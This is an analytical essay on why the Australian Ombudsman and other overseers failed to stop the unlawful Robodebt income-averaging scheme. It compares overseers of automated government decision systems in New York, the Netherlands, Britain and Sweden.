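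The third course was to refer the question to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against federal decisions. Glenn later said he should have done this, and told the Royal Commission he had still doubted the advice he received, InDaily reported. On 8 March 2017, one of the tribunal's members, Terry Carney, had already decided in an individual case that averaging could not prove that a debt existed or how large it was. A referral would have raised the question for the scheme as a whole.

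Both of those steps would have taken time, and Glenn was acting Ombudsman only from January to April 2017. But he could have published the office's doubts without delay, because Macleod's team had already written them down. Macleod favoured this but could not persuade Glenn. DSS had supplied the 2017 advice on condition that the Ombudsman keep it private and not mention it in any report, which may have made the subject awkward to discuss. However, the condition covered the work of DSS's lawyers and did not stop the Ombudsman from publishing an analysis by his own lawyers.

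### Why the two inquiries disagreed about individuals

The Royal Commission put its findings about six people in a sealed chapter and referred the six to the NACC, which published its report in March 2026. The two bodies answered different questions. The Royal Commission found that Wilson and Halbert had each knowingly acted in a way that was intended to mislead the Ombudsman, did mislead it, or both. To refer them, it needed only to consider that its information might raise a corruption issue.

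The NACC had to decide whether each person had engaged in corrupt conduct, which includes breaches of public trust and conduct that could impair the honest or impartial performance of official duties. The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, but Australian law calls for stronger evidence for a grave allegation than for a minor one. In these cases, the decisive issue was what each official knew and intended. The investigators also had new evidence from 39 witnesses, whom they heard in private over 35 days.

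| Conduct | Royal Commission's finding, 2023 | Anti-corruption finding, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Halbert did not mention the 2014 advice on 16 January | Misleading | Not misleading, because the meeting was only about the scope of the inquiry |
| Wilson left the 2014 advice out on 23 February | An attempt to conceal it | Intentional concealment |
| Wilson approved the explanation of 1 March | She knew it was false | She knew it was false and meant to mislead |
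| Halbert helped to settle that explanation | She knew it was false | Not proved; she had relied on incomplete records |
| DSS did not send the 2014 instructions | Deliberate concealment | Not proved; officials probably did not consider them |
| Musolino did not tell DHS executives in 2017 that averaging was unlawful | Dishonest | Not dishonest; she thought the point arguable and had recommended a review |

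The case against Wilson was circumstantial. The NACC accepted that the omission of 23 February, taken alone, might have been innocent, since she was not a lawyer and Hurman and de Burgh had honestly read the request in the same narrow way. The explanation of 1 March was harder to see as innocent because Wilson, unlike the people drafting the reply, had dealt with the proposal in 2015. By her own account, she had accepted then that the scheme needed no legislation because Malisa Golightly of DHS assured her that it would not involve averaging. By mid-January 2017 she knew that it did, so she could hardly have believed the reply's claim that adjustments by DHS had resolved DSS's concerns.

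The NACC also found that Wilson had a motive, since she could expect much of the blame if the Ombudsman found the scheme unlawful. She had allowed DSS to drop its objection without new legal advice, and had later dismissed a colleague's suggestion that they raise concerns with the minister, on the ground that "the Government wants to do it".

Wilson's lawyers replied that she had asked for legal advice as soon as she learned about the averaging, which would be a strange thing to do if she intended to conceal it. They also argued that she was busy with the budget and entitled to rely on her staff. The NACC answered that she had the reply for almost three hours. It also reasoned that a deputy secretary who had really trusted DHS for two years would have been outraged to discover the truth and would have reported it to the head of her department. That argument is weaker, because people respond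 to bad news in different ways. The contradiction between her memory of 2015 and the text she approved is much better evidence.

Halbert, by contrast, had no part in DSS's change of mind in 2015 and no past decision of her own to protect. When she tried to find out how the change had happened, one former colleague said he did not remember, and another sent an account, written mainly from memory, that described a "revised proposal" from DHS. A reader of the March 2015 emails could also think that DSS had gradually come to understand the scheme better. Her summary was mistaken, but it was a reasonable reading of these papers.

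The NACC is less convincing on the missing instructions. It reasoned that Macleod, as a lawyer, would have asked for them specifically if she had thought them relevant. Yet the NACC accepted that her request for any notes, documents or emails relating to the advice plainly covered them, and an overseer cannot name every document it has not seen. There is still little evidence that anyone deliberately withheld the instructions, and Pulford, who knew about them, did not suggest sending them either.

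Part of the NACC's reasoning on Musolino is circular. It gave good grounds for clearing her: she was not a specialist in social security law, she had recommended the review in writing, and nobody had told her that the arguments for averaging were weak and unconvincing. But to show that the scheme's lawfulness was still arguable in January 2017, it also pointed out that the Ombudsman had thoroughly examined DSS's arguments and accepted them. Glenn's report is poor evidence of what a careful lawyer would have concluded in January, because it came out in April, after DSS had misled his office and he had overruled the staff who thought averaging unlawful.

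Kathryn Campbell, who headed DHS, was another of the six. The Royal Commission had found that in January 2017 she told staff to stop working on a request for legal advice so that the Ombudsman would not learn the scheme was unlawful. The NACC concluded that she had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It made corruption findings only against Wilson and Withnell, and referred neither to prosecutors. Their evidence to the investigation was inadmissible in a criminal trial, and the remaining evidence would not have met the criminal standard of proof. The NACC also stressed that serious maladministration is not necessarily corruption, so clearing officials of corruption does not mean that they did their jobs well.

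### How much did the deception matter?

The two inquiries also disagreed about whether the Ombudsman was misled. The Royal Commission found that the false explanation was designed to mislead him and did so. The NACC concluded that Wilson "intentionally misled or attempted to mislead" the Ombudsman, but wrote elsewhere that the draft appendix shows the Ombudsman was "in no way relevantly misled".

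The NACC seems to be right about Macleod's team. They wrote the appendix, or at least still stood by it, nine days after receiving the explanation. They could see from the statute and the system's own rules, without any departmental history, that an annual total cannot prove fortnightly income.

Glenn, who made the decision, is harder to judge. DSS, the department responsible for social security law, had assured him that it had looked into the problem, that DHS had responded and that the scheme now met the legal requirements. A cautious acting Ombudsman might well have hesitated to contradict that in public. The NACC described him as accepting DSS's view, but by his own evidence he still doubted it, and he avoided the question by leaving the subject out of his report.

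Full disclosure would have added little to the legal argument, but it would have shown Glenn that DSS had warned that averaging needed legislation, that DHS had promised to drop it, and that DHS had then used it on a vast scale while DSS did nothing. An ombudsman can publish such findings without deciding any point of law, and the government would have found them very hard to ignore. When Macleod saw the 2014 emails at the hearing, she said that the Ombudsman would have publicly called for action on the scheme, according to The Canberra Times. Her evidence is a good guide to what she would have recommended, but a weaker one to what Glenn would have done, since he had already rejected her advice once.

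The office questioned what DSS told it. Macleod asked for the legal advice, noticed within a day that some was missing, and obtained it after asking again. Her team then reached its own conclusion. The office deferred only at the end, when Glenn neither published that conclusion nor asked anyone outside the office to test it. Wilson's conduct made that choice easier and may have influenced it, but Glenn's office already had the draft appendix, and he needed nobody's permission to publish it.

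## What did the report do once published, and did Robodebt's other overseers do better?

Glenn's report included a letter from DSS, the department that had misled his office. Its head, Finn Pratt, received a draft of the report in March 2017 and replied that DSS was satisfied the scheme was operating "in line with legislative requirements". Glenn gave this assurance substantial weight and printed the letter as an appendix, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Pratt did not know about the 2014 legal advice and had not asked whether any existed. DSS and DHS then cited the Ombudsman's report, including Pratt's statement, to defend the scheme, even though the report's support for the scheme's legality came partly from DSS itself.

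### How ministers used the report

Ministers and officials offered Glenn's report as proof that the scheme was lawful and appropriate. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a reprint of the overview from the Royal Commission's report, lists journalists, opposition politicians, welfare groups, academics and a Senate committee among their critics. When the committee published adverse findings in June 2017, ten weeks after Glenn's report, the government could already cite that report in reply. The Royal Commission found that Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, knew Glenn's report did not resolve the basic objections to the scheme but used its wording to deflect them.

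The report also reassured people inside the government. Michael Keenan, who succeeded Tudge in December 2017, received its executive summary in a briefing pack. Officials told him the scheme's legal basis was "sound" and the Ombudsman had endorsed the scheme's capacity to determine debts accurately. Keenan testified that he relied on the report, although a close reading would have shown him that it did not support the briefing. In June 2018 he approved a plan to stop some people with Robodebts from leaving the country and added that "we can go harder with this measure."

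The Ombudsman's office did little to correct this impression. Four of its staff, including Meers, Durvasula and Macleod, wrote a July 2017 paper about the investigation. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* repeated that the debts were "accurate decisions" on the information DHS had. It also acknowledged that DHS had settled for "an approximate debt figure" when it could have used its legal powers to calculate an exact one. But its lessons were mostly about clearer letters, visible helpline numbers and better screens, even though Macleod's team had concluded in March that averaging had no legal basis.

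That same month Peter Hanks, a senior barrister, argued at an administrative law conference that the scheme did not meet the legislation's requirements. The Royal Commission faulted the Ombudsman's office for, among other things, failing to correct the public record.

### How much of the damage came after the report?

Most of the people affected entered the scheme after its problems had become public. DHS carried out 220,439 reviews before 2017, then 681,292 under a revised version from early 2017 and another 247,459 under a third version from October 2018, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). About 81 per cent of the reviews therefore took place under the two later versions. Not every review led to an unlawful debt, since about 48 per cent of the people who received a first letter under the second version ended up with no debt. DHS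 used averaging for between 52 and 66 per cent of the debts it raised between mid-2017 and mid-2020.

The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. It had budgeted for savings of $4.772 billion. The scheme saved an estimated $406 million and cost $971 million to run and wind up, a net loss of about $565 million. These figures don't include the distress the debts caused. Two mothers told the Royal Commission about sons who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme, and the Commission was confident there had been other such deaths.

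It is harder to say how much of this followed from Glenn's report. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says that DHS paused the scheme in January 2017, the Ombudsman approved it and DHS resumed it. The Attorney-General's Department gives a more complicated account. DHS launched the second version in February, two months before the report, but until August it paused averaging for people who had received a first letter and had not completed a review. The report therefore appeared while DHS was holding back the most harmful part of the scheme, when an adverse finding would have been easiest to act on.

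Ministers were determined to continue, however. Tudge believed that a Cabinet decision bound him to the scheme's main features, and in March 2017 his department was already looking for ways to recover more money. Officials later set aside tribunal rulings and outside legal advice against averaging, so they might have resisted a critical Ombudsman too. But a public finding that the scheme appeared unlawful would have been much harder to dismiss, and it would have given the Senate committee and the welfare groups official support. The Royal Commission thought that effective scrutiny in early 2017 might have made the scheme untenable, or at least cast serious doubt on it. The evidence supports that cautious judgement. The report made it easier for the government to continue, but nobody can say how many of the later reviews a better report would have prevented.

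### The legality section that disappeared in 2019

The Ombudsman's office questioned the legality of averaging again in 2018. DHS replied that averaging used the best available evidence and applied only to people who had not taken the opportunity to supply their own. The office was in a weak position to object, since its staff had written in July 2017 that administrative decisions rest on the best available information. The Royal Commission later pointed out that the best available evidence may still be too poor to support a decision.

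In October 2018 the office began checking whether DHS had carried out its 2017 recommendations. Michael Manthorpe, by then the Ombudsman, sent a draft report to Renée Leon, the new head of DHS, in February 2019. Part 4 of the draft discussed legality. Leon met him on 1 March, and on 8 March she wrote that the legal position was "not uncertain" and that discussing it might influence a court case that had just begun. On 13 March Manthorpe told her he would take the section out.

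Two weeks later, government lawyers told DHS in draft advice that the woman who had brought the court case had good prospects of winning. Leon received this advice on 27 March and an advance copy of the Ombudsman's final report on 29 March, but did not tell Manthorpe that her assurance had been wrong. The Royal Commission found the assurance misleading and concluded that Leon's request was meant to avoid public and political scrutiny, not to protect the court. In Leon's favour, she had asked her chief counsel more than once in 2018 whether the scheme was lawful and had been told emphatically that it was.

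An ombudsman has some reason to keep out of a question before a court. But Manthorpe could have reported that his office had doubts and that a court was considering the matter, which would hardly have swayed a judge. The episode is clearer evidence of an owner's influence than the removal of the 2017 appendix, because DHS asked for a particular section to be removed and the office removed it within five days. It also shows that Glenn's short spell as acting Ombudsman cannot be the whole explanation. DHS officials thought the content of the 2017 report was negotiable, and the Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone in the Ombudsman's office had told them otherwise. Two reports on one scheme are too few to establish that the whole office was captured, but they make isolated error a less convincing explanation.

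### The privacy regulator's unused powers

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner enforces federal privacy law, and Robodebt required DHS to match its records to tax data. The regulator had received $4.7 million over four years to oversee the privacy effects of a related data-matching programme. Three of the six assessments it carried out were relevant to Robodebt. It could have opened an investigation, which would have allowed it to demand documents and make enforceable determinations. Assessments carried no such powers, but the regulator preferred to encourage agencies to comply voluntarily.

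An investigation would probably have found plenty wrong. Under a 2004 protocol, DHS should have destroyed much of the old tax data, but the Royal Commission accepted evidence that DHS had stored it and used it to build the backlog of some 860,000 discrepancies that the scheme was designed to clear. DHS had also abandoned the manual checks that the protocol described. The regulator could have pursued either point without deciding whether averaging was lawful under social security law, and action over the stored data might have cut off the scheme's supply of cases. The Royal Commission called the regulator's response too muted, but acknowledged that it was judging with hindsight.

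The Office of Legal Services Coordination, which monitors legal work across the federal government, had no comparable powers, but in January 2017 it did ask DHS whether the scheme involved a legal issue serious enough to report. DHS maintained that there was no such issue and no legal advice. The office dropped the matter after an unrecorded conversation with DHS's chief counsel. It never asked DSS, which held the 2014 advice.

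### The tribunal rulings that nobody could read

Terry Carney ruled against averaging on 8 March 2017, and Macleod's team reached the same conclusion in a draft dated two days later. The Ombudsman's office seems not to have known about Carney's ruling, because the Administrative Appeals Tribunal did not publish decisions from its first tier.

DHS did know. Carney had directed it to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records, which it could obtain under its own powers. A DHS lawyer found no legal error in the decision and no grounds for appeal. The manager in charge of appeals later accepted that not appealing amounted to admitting Carney was right. DHS followed the tribunal's directions in individual cases but kept averaging everyone else's income, even though the law required the department responsible to take account of relevant tribunal decisions when applying policy.

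DHS justified this by pointing out that tribunal members disagreed about averaging. But it did not tell other members about the adverse rulings or its choice not to challenge them, so it helped preserve the disagreement it relied on. An appeal would have taken the question to a higher tier. In 2018 DSS discontinued an appeal against another adverse decision. Internal advice had noted that the appeal would bring the legality of averaging into public view.

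Carney's views did reach some officials after he published an article in April 2018. The article and a tribunal decision that relied on it prompted DSS to consult the law firm Clayton Utz. In a draft that August, the firm advised that averaging annual tax data to work out a person's entitlement was not permissible. DSS paid for the advice but never had it finalised and did not act on it. In the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), Carney accuses the government of "gaming" administrative and judicial review. He is hardly a neutral witness, since DHS disregarded his own rulings, but its handling of those cases supports his accusation.

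### The consultants' undelivered report

DHS also paid for a reviewer of its own, the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), and supervised its work closely. Kathryn Campbell, then the head of DHS, approached PwC on 31 January 2017, while the Ombudsman's investigation was under way. PwC's task was to improve the scheme's processes, and its team worked in DHS's offices close to Golightly and McNamara, who were also dealing with the Ombudsman's draft. PwC's first invoice, for half the fee, was $469,622.

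Emails reproduced by the National Anti-Corruption Commission show how the work changed. In March, McNamara wrote that Golightly wanted to know within weeks how to "increase revenue while minimising outlays", and that the pressure came from Campbell and the minister. In April, Golightly sent PwC long lists of changes to its slides for the minister's office. Late one evening she asked for a clear statement that an online system was still the right approach, "if it is PwC's view", and the partner in charge agreed 13 minutes later. PwC's staff had apparently said much the same earlier, so the statement may have been sincere. But on 28 April, PwC consultant Shane West questioned how far the team was "selling the message of Malisa in particular" instead of presenting its own analysis. He also worried that DHS would not make the changes the scheme needed.

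The consultants briefed the minister on 22 May, and at about the same time DHS gave PwC a second contract, for implementation. PwC had almost finished a written report criticising the scheme, but DHS paid the rest of the fee without receiving the report. The Royal Commission concluded that Campbell had stopped it because its details would damage DHS's reputation and her own. The anti-corruption investigators who cleared Campbell had demanded that PwC hand over any record of such an instruction. PwC produced eight documents, none of which contained one. Whoever made the decision, neither PwC nor DHS had to explain publicly why the report DHS had paid for did not exist.

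### Why the court cases succeeded

In February 2019, Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to review her debt. DHS responded much as it had to the tribunal. It recalculated her debt from other evidence, eventually to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. But government lawyers had been forced to assess the scheme's chances in court because of the case, and they recommended seeking an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior law officer. DHS took five months to prepare the request. His opinion arrived on 24 September 2019, and the government took another eight weeks to announce that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income.

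By then a second woman, Deanna Amato, had sued, and the government's own barrister had advised that it had no arguable defence. The government settled her case in November, and the court declared that averaged income information could not prove that a debt existed. Recipients began a class action on the day of the government's announcement. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose part of it, and the refunds followed.

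| Who examined the scheme | Conclusion about averaging | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman's staff, March 2017 | No legal basis | Glenn left it out of his report |
| Tribunal members, from 2017 | Several held that it could not prove a debt | DHS corrected individual cases |
| PwC, 2017 | Legality was not part of its task | DHS never received the critical report |
| Clayton Utz, 2018 | Not permissible | DSS left the advice in draft |
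| Privacy regulator | Did not rule on it | DHS faced no enforcement action |
| Solicitor-General and Federal Court, 2019 | Could not establish a debt by itself | The government ended the practice |

Several lawyers had found the right answer by 2018, so finding it was evidently not the hard part. Independence was not enough to give an answer any effect. Carney was independent of DHS and ruled clearly against it, but DHS could confine his ruling to one person's file because the tribunal had power only over the case in front of it and almost nobody else could read the decision. DSS, as the client, could simply leave the Clayton Utz advice in draft.

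DHS had less control over litigants. It could cancel Masterton's debt, but it could not stop Amato from suing, and a court would eventually require it to defend averaging in public or concede. Litigation was still a slow and unreliable safeguard, because it depended on individuals willing to sue the government over debts that DHS could cancel at any time.

The Ombudsman could not have forced DHS to stop, but he could have told the public what the tribunal was telling only the people whose cases it heard. Publicity alone might not have been enough, since Hanks's speech changed nothing. But Hanks was a private barrister, and ministers did not need to answer him while they could cite a report from the Commonwealth Ombudsman.

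## Have overseers in other countries deferred to the owners of automated systems?

Robodebt's overseers all dealt with the same two Australian departments, so their failures might have local causes. Seven overseers in the United States, the Netherlands, Britain and Sweden provide a comparison. Two of them struggled to see the systems they were meant to study, one accepted the system owner's account for eight years, and two were right but lacked the power to make the owner listen. The last two, both Dutch audit offices, published critical findings with fewer obstacles.

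### New York City's task force and the missing list

New York City set up its Automated Decision Systems Task Force in May 2018 to recommend rules for the city's own use of such systems. A bill that city council member James Vacca introduced in August 2017 would have gone further, making agencies publish the source code of systems that targeted services, imposed penalties or guided policing. City officials objected that the bill was impractical, would create security risks and might let people game the systems. A later draft instead required a public list of systems and added a task force. By December only the task force was left, according to *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson 2019), a "shadow report" by outside groups. The report's publisher, the AI Now Institute, was co-founded by a task force member, Meredith Whittaker, so the account is not neutral.

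The law gave the task force 18 months to answer six questions, such as how people could get an explanation of an automated decision and how the city could tell whether a system disadvantaged a protected group. The mayor appointed the 20 members. Nine of them, including all three chairs, worked for the city. The lead chair, Jeff Thamkittikasem, ran the Mayor's Office of Operations. The members were volunteers who relied on city staff for research and administration. They had no right to inspect any system, and the law did not require agencies to disclose proprietary information or anything that might interfere with police operations.

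At a council hearing in April 2019, 11 months after the mayor appointed the task force's members, Thamkittikasem testified that the city did not plan to list its systems for the task force or the public. The chairs admitted that the task force had not agreed on what counted as a system and had not reviewed any, though outside members had repeatedly asked to. A week later, the AI Now Institute published its own chart of known systems, compiled from press reports and public documents.

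The official report by the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) confirms the dispute in more diplomatic language. Some members "strongly believed" that they needed to see examples of automated systems, while others raised legal, privacy and commercial objections. The members eventually reviewed four examples, from the police, fire, education and transportation departments. The report names the departments but contains no findings about their systems.

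The argument over definitions raised a real problem, even if it was also a delaying tactic. The law covered any computerised algorithm that helped to make a decision, which could include a spreadsheet that adds up a column. Some members feared that such a broad definition would make their recommendations unworkable, while others feared that a narrower one would leave out important systems. A list of real systems to discuss would have made the disagreement easier to settle.

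The task force recommended a central city body to guide agencies, answer the public's questions and develop ways of checking for discrimination. Some members wanted this body to have enforcement powers, but others disagreed, and the report includes only what the group could agree on. The task force conceded that consensus sometimes meant "adopting more generalized recommendations over alternatives with greater specificity". Nine of the 20 members were city officials, so seeking consensus in effect gave the system owner a veto over the wording. The outside members had secure jobs elsewhere and criticised the city openly at its own public forums, but the findings were less blunt.

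The mayor responded by creating the post of algorithms management and policy officer in the office that Thamkittikasem ran. Members of the task force praised the step in a city press release. Rashida Richardson, who edited the shadow report, dismissed it as an effort "to seem like they did something", according to Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019). MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* (2019) reported that the city also had to defend itself against public criticism from a member of the task force. New York State's comptroller audited the city's use of AI and found in February 2023 that the city still had no effective framework for governing it.

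### The Dutch court that accepted "all or nothing"

The Dutch Council of State had the formal protections that New York's task force lacked. Its judges serve until retirement, agencies must give it every document relevant to a case, and its rulings bind the government. One division advises on draft laws, and another is the highest court for disputes over childcare benefits. From 2011 to October 2019, that court upheld a reading of the law that left many families in severe debt.

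The tax authority made huge numbers of benefit decisions by computer. It paid parents advances towards childcare costs and checked their entitlement afterwards. Parents had to prove that they had paid the full cost, including their own contribution. The law did not specify what should happen if they could prove only part of it. The tax authority decided that these parents were entitled to nothing for that year and had to repay the whole advance.

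In one case, parents had received €15,937 for 2014 and could not account for €2,174.30. Under the all-or-nothing reading, they owed the full sum they had received, more than seven times the amount in doubt.

*Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021), the Raad van State's examination of its own conduct, explains how the court came to accept this. The earliest cases involved parents who could prove almost nothing. One couple could account for only €1,600 of some €60,000. The strict reading seemed to fit such cases, and the court adopted it without much explanation. The court then applied it to parents with far smaller gaps in their records, including one who could not account for €190 and had to repay thousands. Between 2008 and 2020 the court ruled in 1,591 childcare benefit cases, about 1,000 of which concerned benefits that the tax authority had cut to zero.

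The judges depended on the tax authority to tell them what happened to families afterwards, because disputes over debt collection went to the civil courts. When they asked at hearings, the authority's representatives always said that parents who had not acted with intent or gross negligence could pay in 24 monthly instalments that took account of their means, and that the authority would not collect the rest. The judges concluded that the consequences were manageable. But the authority ignored some of the parents' other debts when it worked out what they could afford, so even families with a payment plan could face forced collection.

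The judges also could not tell from the appeals that the tax authority used risk profiles, data on dual nationality and a blacklist to look for fraud. Parents had not complained about these practices, and few could have known about them. A court that considers only the complaints people bring will have difficulty discovering how a system selected those people.

The court did hear the opposite view from judges at the Rotterdam district court, who were already reducing repayments in proportion to the shortfall and explained why in a letter. The Council's judges discussed the letter with lower-court colleagues in February 2014 and later among themselves, but they did not change their position and never replied. They debated the question intensively in 2014 and again in 2016. Some judges and staff lawyers later recalled that the emphasis on consistent rulings had made it hard to raise their unease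 about the outcomes. From 2015 the court also helped settle about 100 cases, which brought relief to the parents involved. It did not tell the lower courts about these settlements, and it now thinks they distracted it from changing the rule.

In October 2019, without any change to the law by Parliament, the court reinterpreted the same provisions and found that they did allow proportionate repayments. Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration quoted in DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), argued that nothing had obliged the tax authority to demand such sums or the courts to approve them.

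The court now accepts that it could and should have changed course earlier, and it has apologised, but there are arguments in its defence. Parliament had deliberately left out a clause allowing exceptions for hardship, although the Council's own advisory division had warned that a mass scheme needed one. After several fraud scandals, members of parliament kept pressing the government to be stricter, and in 2014 they voted down a request to investigate how harsh the recoveries were. A minority of legal scholars still think the court's original reading was defensible.

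The self-examination followed a parliamentary committee's finding in December 2020 that the administrative courts had neglected their duty to protect individual citizens, as Universiteit Leiden's *Ymre Schuurmans appointed on Council of State’s external reflection committee* (2021) explains. The court's president led the work, and an external committee supervised it. The court's admissions are credible because it had little reason to invent them. Its explanations need more caution, especially its emphasis on incomplete information from the tax authority, which shifts part of the blame away from the court. The judges could have demanded figures on debt collection at any time.

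The court probably had no general bias towards the tax authority, since it ruled against the authority on other questions over the same period. In 2016 it barred the authority from recovering benefits more than five years old and from demanding repayment over rounding differences. In March 2017 it held that the authority had broken the rules when it abruptly stopped paying a group of parents. But the court deferred on the central question for eight years, and its judges seem to have absorbed the view, then common in parliament and the press, that leniency would encourage fraud.

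In the Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021), the Commission called the failings serious and systemic, and found that they involved every branch of government. It added that the mechanisms of the rule of law did eventually work. Some parents had lost their cases years before that.

### Second Sight and the Post Office

Britain's state-owned Post Office began using Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches around 2000. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the subpostmaster who ran the branch usually had to cover it, and the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. In 2012, under pressure from members of parliament led by James Arbuthnot, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants, to investigate whether Horizon might be at fault. The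 members of parliament agreed to the choice of firm, but the Post Office paid it and could end its contract.

Second Sight depended on the Post Office and Fujitsu for transaction data, internal emails and prosecution files. In its interim report of July 2013, it disclosed two software defects that had affected 76 branches. It also said it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems with the software, and the Post Office emphasised this in public. The qualification "so far" was easy to leave out, as was Glenn's qualification about the accuracy of Robodebt debts.

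The interim report caused alarm inside the Post Office. Later that month Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that a Fujitsu engineer had given evidence for the prosecution without telling the courts about defects he knew of. Clarke's advice did not become public until 2020.

Second Sight then examined individual cases for a mediation scheme and asked for the full prosecution files. One of its investigators, Ian Henderson, told a parliamentary committee in February 2015 that the Post Office had not provided them. The Post Office terminated the firm's contract the following month. In its last report, in April, Second Sight concluded that Horizon could in some circumstances be flawed from the user's point of view, and criticised how the Post Office had investigated shortfalls. The Post Office rejected these conclusions and treated the report as confidential.

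In December 2019 a High Court judge found that defects in the Post Office's Horizon system had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu staff could alter those accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. Sir Wyn Williams, who led a public inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. He found that Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office maintained that its data was always accurate.

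Henderson told the inquiry in 2024 that the Post Office had obstructed his work and that he had come to suspect a cover-up. He had his firm's reputation to defend, but documents shown to the inquiry support part of his account. In a 2013 note, the chief executive, Paula Vennells, wrote that her general counsel, who had dealt with Second Sight, had possibly put her own integrity as a lawyer above the interests of the business. The Post Office evidently expected some control over the review. Second Sight never gave it the conclusion it wanted, but the Post Office could still withhold files and decide when the work ended.

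### Sweden's inspectorate and the fraud model

Försäkringskassan, Sweden's social insurance agency, used a statistical model to decide whom to investigate for wrongly claiming the benefit for parents who stay home with a sick child. In 2018 the Social Insurance Inspectorate examined the model and concluded that, as designed, it did not treat people equally. The agency disputed the analysis and kept using the model.

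*Det här är Inspektionen för socialförsäkringen* (Ighe, 2022), a presentation by the director-general of Sweden's Social Insurance Inspectorate, describes an authority with 51 staff under the Ministry of Health and Social Affairs. The inspectorate conducts some reviews at the government's request and others on its own initiative, but it cannot impose sanctions or issue binding rules. The government also has considerable control over how it operates, and in January 2018 ordered it to move from Stockholm to Gothenburg, which took until August 2019. No evidence connects the move with the inspectorate's criticism of any agency, but such an order can disrupt an overseer without changing its legal independence.

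In November 2024, six years after the inspectorate's warning, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet and the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports published their own analysis of the model, using data that the inspectorate held. They found that the model wrongly flagged women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree more often than others.

Sweden's national audit office, Riksrevisionen (2026), later examined how seven agencies, including Försäkringskassan, guard against ethnic discrimination in decisions about individuals. It concluded that the state's work was ineffective and mostly reactive, and that the agencies were weakest at identifying risks in advance. The audit covered many kinds of decisions and is not a verdict on the fraud model. But in 2018 the inspectorate had given Försäkringskassan the kind of early warning that the auditors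 found lacking, and the agency had rejected it.

### Two audit offices that criticised the system owner

The Rotterdam Court of Audit, which examines the city's administration for its elected council, reported on the city's algorithms in April 2021. One of them scored welfare recipients on their risk of breaking the rules. The auditors warned that information such as a person's command of Dutch could stand in for ethnic origin, and that nobody had a clear view of the algorithms' overall risks. Rotterdam stopped using the scoring model later that year. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* obtained the model and showed in 2023 that it gave higher scores to women, parents and people who spoke little Dutch, which supported the auditors' concern.

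The Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, tested nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that six failed at least one of its basic requirements. The police, for example, had not checked a system for predicting where crimes would happen for bias. The auditors had published their requirements in January 2021, so an agency that failed could not easily argue that they had made up the standard to suit the result. They also avoided New York's long argument over definitions by choosing particular systems to test.

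Both offices have a legal right to documents, choose their own subjects and publish their own reports. They ask the body under review to comment on the draft and print its response alongside their findings. Timing may also have helped the Rotterdam auditors. The Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits affair three months earlier, and few politicians would have wanted to defend a model that might discriminate against welfare recipients.

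### The Dutch ombudsman's early warning

*Geen powerplay maar fair play* (van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017), an August 2017 report by investigators at the office of the Dutch National Ombudsman, describes the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families who used the same childminding agency. The tax authority had abruptly stopped their childcare benefits in 2014 during a fraud investigation. The ombudsman recommended an apology and compensation.

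He could not order either. He invited the tax authority to respond within three months, as it acknowledged in its reply of 7 November (Belastingdienst, 2017). In September, officials had sent the responsible minister a briefing on the legal consequences of apologising, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang de juridische gevolgen van excuses aan burgers* (2017). Ministries normally take legal advice before admitting fault, but the briefing does suggest that liability was an early concern.

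The government's public position at the time was mild. In written answers to parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2017), it said the methods of the tax authority (Belastingdienst) had suited the political climate of 2013 and 2014. It conceded that, with hindsight, they had not always produced the desired result and that individual parents had suffered inconvenience. In 2018 the Belastingdienst went further, admitting that it should have established whether the families were entitled to the benefits before stopping them, and that it had paid too little attention to their point of view.

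An apology took even longer, coming five years after the authority stopped the payments. In a Tweede Kamer debate in the 2018–19 session, a member of parliament said it had followed six sets of parliamentary questions, reports from the ombudsman and the children's ombudsman, and a cancelled debate. According to Nextens, the ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, also had to repeat his request for a solution for the families after the Council of State accepted that one of them had been unable to pay for childcare because the benefit had stopped.

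His report did not persuade the Council of State's judges either. The Council suspects that they did not think the criticism applied to them, because they had already ruled in favour of parents from the same group in March 2017. The report concerned a few hundred families and one fraud investigation, so readers could treat it as an isolated episode. But it also showed how badly the tax authority's recoveries could damage a household, and the Council now admits that it recognised the scale of this too late.

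### How the seven compare

The table sets out who controlled each of the six conditions of independence.

| Overseer | Appointment and tenure | Money | Choice of question | Access to evidence | Wording | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York task force | Mayor; temporary | Unpaid members, city support staff | Six topics set by law | No right; four examples | Consensus that included city officials | Mayor, within ten days |
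| Council of State | Judges serve until retirement | State budget | Only disputes that parents brought | Legal right, little used on debt collection | Own | Own |
| Second Sight | Post Office could dismiss it | Post Office | Agreed with the Post Office and members of parliament | Depended on the Post Office, which held back files | Own | Post Office kept the last report confidential |
| Swedish inspectorate | Government | Government | Own and government's | Had data on the people selected | Own | Own |
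| Rotterdam Court of Audit | City council; fixed term | City budget | Own | Legal right | Own, with the city's response | Own |
| Netherlands Court of Audit | Members serve until retirement | State budget | Own | Legal right | Own, with ministers' responses | Own |
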